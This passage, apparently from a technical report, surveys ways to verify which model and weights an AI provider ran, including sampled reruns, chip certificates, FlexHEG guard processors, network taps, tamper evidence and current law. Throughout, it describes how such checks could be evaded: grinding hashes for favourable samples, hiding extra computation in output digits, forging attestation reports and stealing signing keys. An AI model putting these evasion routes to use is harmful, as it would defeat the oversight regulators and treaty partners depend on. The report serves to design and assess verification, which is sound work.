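| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of reruns depends on f but hardly on the total number of answers. If the company gives a million similar answers a day, 2,995 reruns add about 0.3% to its computation. If it instead proved each sampled answer, and each answer was as long as Sable's 4,096-token example, the proofs would cost about $190 at Sable's price.

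If a rerun reveals a swap only 80% of the time, the verifier has to replace f with 0.8f. With f = 1%, 299 reruns then have a 91% chance of detecting a swap, instead of 95%. False alarms cause more trouble. If 0.1% of honest answers fail the comparison, an honest company will average about three mismatches in 2,995 reruns, and will have at least one 95% of the time. A company that swaps 0.1% of its answers would average about six. The verifier would have to compare the number of mismatches with the number expected from an honest company, or investigate each one.

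Sampling is unlikely to catch a single forbidden answer. If one of a million answers is forbidden, rerunning 2,995 chosen at random has a 0.3% chance of including it. But a regulator who already suspects a particular output y can rerun that one directly.

The company must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will choose. In a proof that anyone can check later, no verifier is present to choose, so a hash of the company's own data usually determines the sample. A dishonest company can then keep changing an irrelevant detail until it gets a favourable sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt's chance must be below about 2⁻¹⁰⁴. Meeting that limit takes 105 samples in each of three groups if half of the computation is wrong, and 691 if a tenth is wrong. Song's default is 105, so a company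 could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer without being reliably detected.

Checking fewer values can make a proof much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to all the intermediate values of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The company then opens only the values along sampled paths through the network. One such check could miss a small change, but an auditor can repeat it over many answers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run of sampled proofs of whole layers on a 70-billion-parameter model.

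## Designs proposed for AI agreements and regulation

Rerunning a sample of answers can reveal a swap only if the company's records are complete. Several groups have therefore designed systems in which a device called the root of trust, rather than the company, makes the records. They put this device inside the AI chip, in a small processor beside the chip, or in the surrounding network and building.

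### Certificates from the AI chip

Baker and colleagues describe *workload certificates*, in which a chip signs a statement of how it produced a result. The design relies on *secure boot*, which allows a chip to run only system software that an approved party has signed. It works roughly like this:

1. When the company loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
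2. The system software checks this declaration against the code and the data while the job runs.
3. The chip signs a certificate, or a log that the verifier can test later.
4. The chip counts the certificates it has issued, so that the company can't quietly discard one.

Step 2 is an open problem. A company could label an approved file as the weights while its code unpacks other weights from what looks like user data. The system software would have to work out which numbers the job uses as weights, even if somebody has disguised them.

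Step 4 goes beyond the five links, which concern a single run. If a chip has counted 500 certificates and the company hands over 480, 20 are missing. The verifier can also add up computing time. If 1,000 chips run for 30 days, they provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates account for only 600,000, the company has to explain the other 120,000.

The chip holds the key that signs certificates, but the chip maker normally decides which system software is acceptable. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could make this decision instead if the maker's approval key is revoked. A rival state would then still depend on the maker's circuits, but no longer on its software.

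If the chip is sound, certificates cover the identity, execution and report links. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies for confidential computing and root of trust. Some hardware flaws can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

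### A small guard beside an unverified chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a *guarantee processor*. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It can read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip, and can encrypt and sign what it sends out. One guarantee processor could serve several chips. Because the guarantee processor makes the records, the verifier doesn't have to trust the AI chip or its supplier, and the chip's design can remain secret.

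IFP, a US think tank, published a proposal by one of FlexHEG's designers that adds detail. The guard would sign with a key that nobody can copy. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its secrets and disable the chip. The guard would also accept firmware updates signed with a second key. That key is sensitive too, because anyone who can sign an update can change what the guard reports. According to Ansari, FlexHEG's designers suggest that operating licences could require approval from all or most of a group of governments. The same rule could apply to updates.

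The guard can also enforce rules by blocking forbidden jobs. This power isn't needed to prove which software ran, and it makes agreement harder because a state may fear that others will switch off its chips.

A guard is much better suited to formal verification than an AI chip. It has to hash, encrypt, compare and sign, and it doesn't need to be one of the fastest processors of its generation. Its designers can use a simple core like the ones researchers have already verified, make it with older manufacturing equipment so that inspectors can examine it, and publish the whole design. The theorem they need to prove is also fairly short: every message that crosses the boundary appears in the log, unchanged and in order, and no message crosses any other way.

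The obstacle is that a small processor can't hash data as fast as AI hardware moves it. Baker and colleagues put traffic between AI chips and their memory, or between neighbouring AI chips, at around a terabyte per second, and traffic between servers at around 100 gigabytes per second. The processor would therefore have to direct faster circuits, which would need proofs of their own. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider both an interlock and repurposing the card that connects a server to the network. Using an existing card would save effort but add its circuits and firmware to the trusted computing base. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a guard.

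### What a guard can infer from outside

Suppose the guard records that weights W and input x entered the chip and that y came out. This record shows which bytes crossed the boundary, but not whether the chip used them. A compromised chip could have kept other weights from an earlier job and used those instead.

Baker and colleagues suggest a test that limits this. The guard sends the chip enough random data to fill most of its memory, then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, and the guard would notice if the chip stored it elsewhere. If a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory returns 75 gigabytes of random data, it has at most 5 gigabytes for anything else. A hidden model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 16 gigabytes, so it wouldn't fit. The result holds only for the moment of the test.

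The verifier can also rerun some of the recorded kernels on machines that both sides have secured. Baker and colleagues include this step to check that the chip's instruction set works as declared. Rerunning kernels gives some evidence for the fidelity link, even for a chip with no published semantics, but only for the instructions and data in the sample. The verifier needs another chip that can run the same kernels. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees estimated that emulating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip. At that rate, one second of a GPU's work would take nearly three hours to emulate on similar hardware.

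Nobody has yet shown how to prove from these records that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. A chip could do extra work and hide the results in the last digits of its normal output. Harack and colleagues point out that a verifier would expect only rounding noise in those digits. The guard alone therefore covers the report link and establishes which weights the chip received. Reruns can add the behaviour link, because they show that B and W give y.

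### Open designs for the root of trust

Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra as the basis for the guard because anyone can inspect these designs. OpenTitan is an open-source security chip that Google launched with partners in 2019. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, a block that chip makers build into larger chips to control start-up and sign attestation reports.

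Researchers have verified several parts of OpenTitan. *Galápagos* (Zhou, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) proved cryptographic code correct for OpenTitan's 256-bit accelerator and for a 32-bit RISC-V processor, and reported that OpenTitan was deploying verified code from the project. The CHERIoT-Ibex team's method exposed a memory-protection error in Ibex, OpenTitan's main processor.

The closest result to a verified guard also uses Ibex. Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (*Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems*, 2024) verified a small device that signs certificates. They proved that its 2,300 lines of code and 13,500 lines of Verilog reveal nothing, even through timing, beyond what a 40-line specification allows. A guard would need a similar signing function as well as the fast circuits that watch the AI chip. The signing device is much simpler than a complete OpenTitan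 chip.

Caliptra's public source files include formal properties for some of its cryptographic circuits, but these cover only individual blocks. Even a proof that all of Caliptra is correct would not be enough for a verifier. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust inside a secret chip could be a decoy, so the verifier also has to establish that the root of trust controls the rest of the chip. A separate guard makes this easier to check, because inspectors can trace the connections on a circuit board.

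### Network taps and a neutral data centre

A verifier can also leave the servers as they are and record the traffic between them with a *network tap*. At 100 gigabytes per second, the traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap has to store a sample or only hashes. It also can't record anything that stays inside a server. NVIDIA sells a rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs that can hold a large model, so a tap outside it might record the weights only when the machine loads them.

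Harack and colleagues combine network records with a second data centre:

1. Both sides inspect the company's data centre and install network hardware that sends hashes of the traffic to the verifier. The company keeps the data.
2. The company later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there compare the data with the earlier hashes, which prevents the company from substituting other data.
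4. The verifier supplies secret tests. The computers run them on the data and release only the results.
5. The neutral data centre deletes the data in a way that both sides can check.

The computers in the neutral data centre use TEEs, which are safer there because neither side has unsupervised access to the machines. If the two sides can't agree on one network device, each could install its own. Both devices would hash the same traffic, and any mismatch would raise an alarm.

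This scheme alone doesn't cover computations that use outside tools such as the internet, as those of many AI agents do, because the model can then send and receive data beyond the monitored network.

| Design | What it records | Keys | Links it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates from the AI chip | code, weights, inputs and outputs, as the chip's system software identifies them | signing key in the chip; maker normally approves the software | identity, execution and report, if the chip is sound |
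| Guard processor | data entering and leaving the enclosure | signing key in the guard; control of updates to be negotiated | which weights entered, and report; behaviour and some evidence of fidelity through reruns |
| Network taps | samples or hashes of traffic between servers | keys in the taps; both sides can add encryption keys | the same as a guard, with less of the traffic visible |
| Inspection alone | equipment, connections and seals | none | none directly, but it supports the root of trust |

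### Tamper evidence

FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to be *tamper-proof*, so nobody can alter its contents without destroying them. Harack and colleagues describe such hardware as theoretical. *Tamper-evident* hardware only has to show afterwards that somebody interfered with it. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for AI agreements, and compares it to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, which look for signs that a state has diverted nuclear material.

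The argument depends on who the adversary is:

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What the hardware should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding costs or reporting | mostly through firmware and software | cheating costs more than complying |
| Well-funded group outside government | selected physical attacks, such as measuring power use | cheating costs more than complying |
| State | editing circuits, or altering chips before delivery | attacks leave traces that inspectors can find |

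A state laboratory can open a chip and change its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical and would leave marks on each one. This argument is strong for violations that need many altered chips. It is weaker for a claim about which software ran, because one stolen key may be enough to sign false reports. The verifier can reduce this risk by keeping a register of which key belongs in which sealed enclosure. Some attacks also leave no mark. An attacker can measure power use from outside a sealed box, and a chip altered at the factory looks the same before and after sealing.

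Ansari's table puts companies in the weakest group, which seems too optimistic for a large cloud provider. Mior forged attestation reports entirely through software, and a large cloud provider also has engineers and unlimited access to its own machines.

Harack and colleagues mention simple seals such as glitter glue, whose random pattern inspectors photograph and later compare, as well as cameras and acoustic sensors. A device could also answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to modify it unnoticed unless somebody had already copied its key.

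Repairs are a bigger practical problem, because AI chips fail often. If a quarter of the interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run had required opening an enclosure, the site would have needed an inspector about twice a day.

### How soon the designs could be ready

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". A September paper used the same scale for Ansari's twenty inference mechanisms:

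| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | currently deployable |
| Remote attestation built on commercial TEEs | near-term |
| Inference attested by a TEE | near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands a hostile state | requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | requires R&D |
| Certificate for each output | requires R&D |

The September paper uses "near-term" to mean roughly two to three years and "requires R&D" to mean five to ten. The ratings are mostly one person's reading of published work. A second rater repeated seven of the September ratings and agreed on five.

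Readiness doesn't imply security. Ansari also tested each inference mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three skill levels with four roles, such as the company running the model or the person using it. Inference attested by a TEE was adequate against two, partly effective against six and inadequate against one, and the other three didn't apply. Certificates for each output weren't adequate against any of the twelve.

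Ansari cites an estimate that new features inside AI chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to reach enough chips. Harack and colleagues think separate devices could be designed, built and installed much sooner, perhaps after several months of focused work. They also say the difficulty and cost of hashing network traffic at scale are unknown, so the shorter estimate fits a simple device better than a complete system. Close coverage could require a device for every AI chip, which Baker and colleagues say would mean making and installing millions.

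IFP proposes spending about $30 million over three years to develop FlexHEG into a prototype tested in realistic conditions, after which industry would take over. The proposal's author helped design FlexHEG, so the cost estimate comes from an advocate. Ansari quotes the designers as saying early versions may have to compromise on security.

### What each kind of verifier needs

A customer who worries that a provider will substitute a cheaper model could rely on TEE attestation once providers offer it. Forging a report would take most providers more effort than the savings would justify, and the customer can change provider if something looks wrong.

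Ansari rates TEE attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation. Given the attacks on current TEEs, a regulator probably shouldn't rely on attestation alone when a large company runs its own machines. But the regulator can also use legal powers to demand the weights, inspect the machines without notice and question the engineers who installed the model, and it can rerun sampled answers on its own hardware. To deceive the regulator, the company would then have to defeat several independent checks.

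A rival state can't use the other country's courts, and may trust none of the chip makers involved. Ansari finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty, apart from inspection, are mostly the least developed. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of evidence that fail for different reasons: features of the AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If three methods each missed 30% of violations independently, together they would miss 2.7%. But if two relied on the same flawed guard, the figure would be higher.

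The layers also provide different evidence. A power meter can show that a data centre did more work than it declared, but not which weights it used. An engineer who replaced the model can report the replacement, and a whistleblower programme needs no new hardware. But nobody knows how many people would speak up, especially against their own government. Baker and colleagues conclude that determined states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems.

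### The dispute over provably compliant hardware

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro propose *provably compliant hardware*, which would carry out an action only after checking a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal specification. They include GPUs among the devices that could work this way. A powerful AI could write the proofs, because the device would check them itself.

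*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, develops this into a general framework. The framework needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that produces a certificate showing that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things. A proof that an AI system will cause no harm would need an accurate model of people, societies and biology, along with measurements that nobody can take. Dickson also doubts that a machine can come with a guarantee. Whoever receives the machine can check the proof in moments, but has to keep inspecting the machine to know that the proof applies to it.

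DDRop and Mior support the point about machines, since both succeeded through parts of the system that an ISA semantics doesn't describe. Dickson's objection is much weaker against a claim such as "this guard logged every message", because engineers can specify that claim in full and the physical assumptions concern only a circuit and a sealed box that inspectors can examine. Dalrymple and colleagues partly accept the objection, because their certificates hold only relative to a model.

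Later work by AI agents on the xv6 proof supports Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that AI would make long proofs practical, but it doesn't help with physical inspection. FlexHEG relies on an enclosure for the physical part of verification. Ansari reports that its designers now consider fully automatic compliance checks on the device unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

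### What the law requires

No major AI law in force in late 2026 appears to require companies to prove with hardware attestation which software or weights they ran. In April, Ansari found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on companies' own figures for training computation, with no independent technical check.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act allows the European Commission to evaluate such models and request access to them, including their source code, but it doesn't require attestation. The US executive order that required reports on large training runs was revoked in January 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. According to Ansari's September paper, the computation thresholds in all three places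 apply to training and not to inference, which is where a question about output y arises.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require attestation. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to be able to verify their location. Location verification could show which country a chip was in, but not which model it was running.

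International agreements haven't filled the gap. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation couldn't be verified if states adopted them today.
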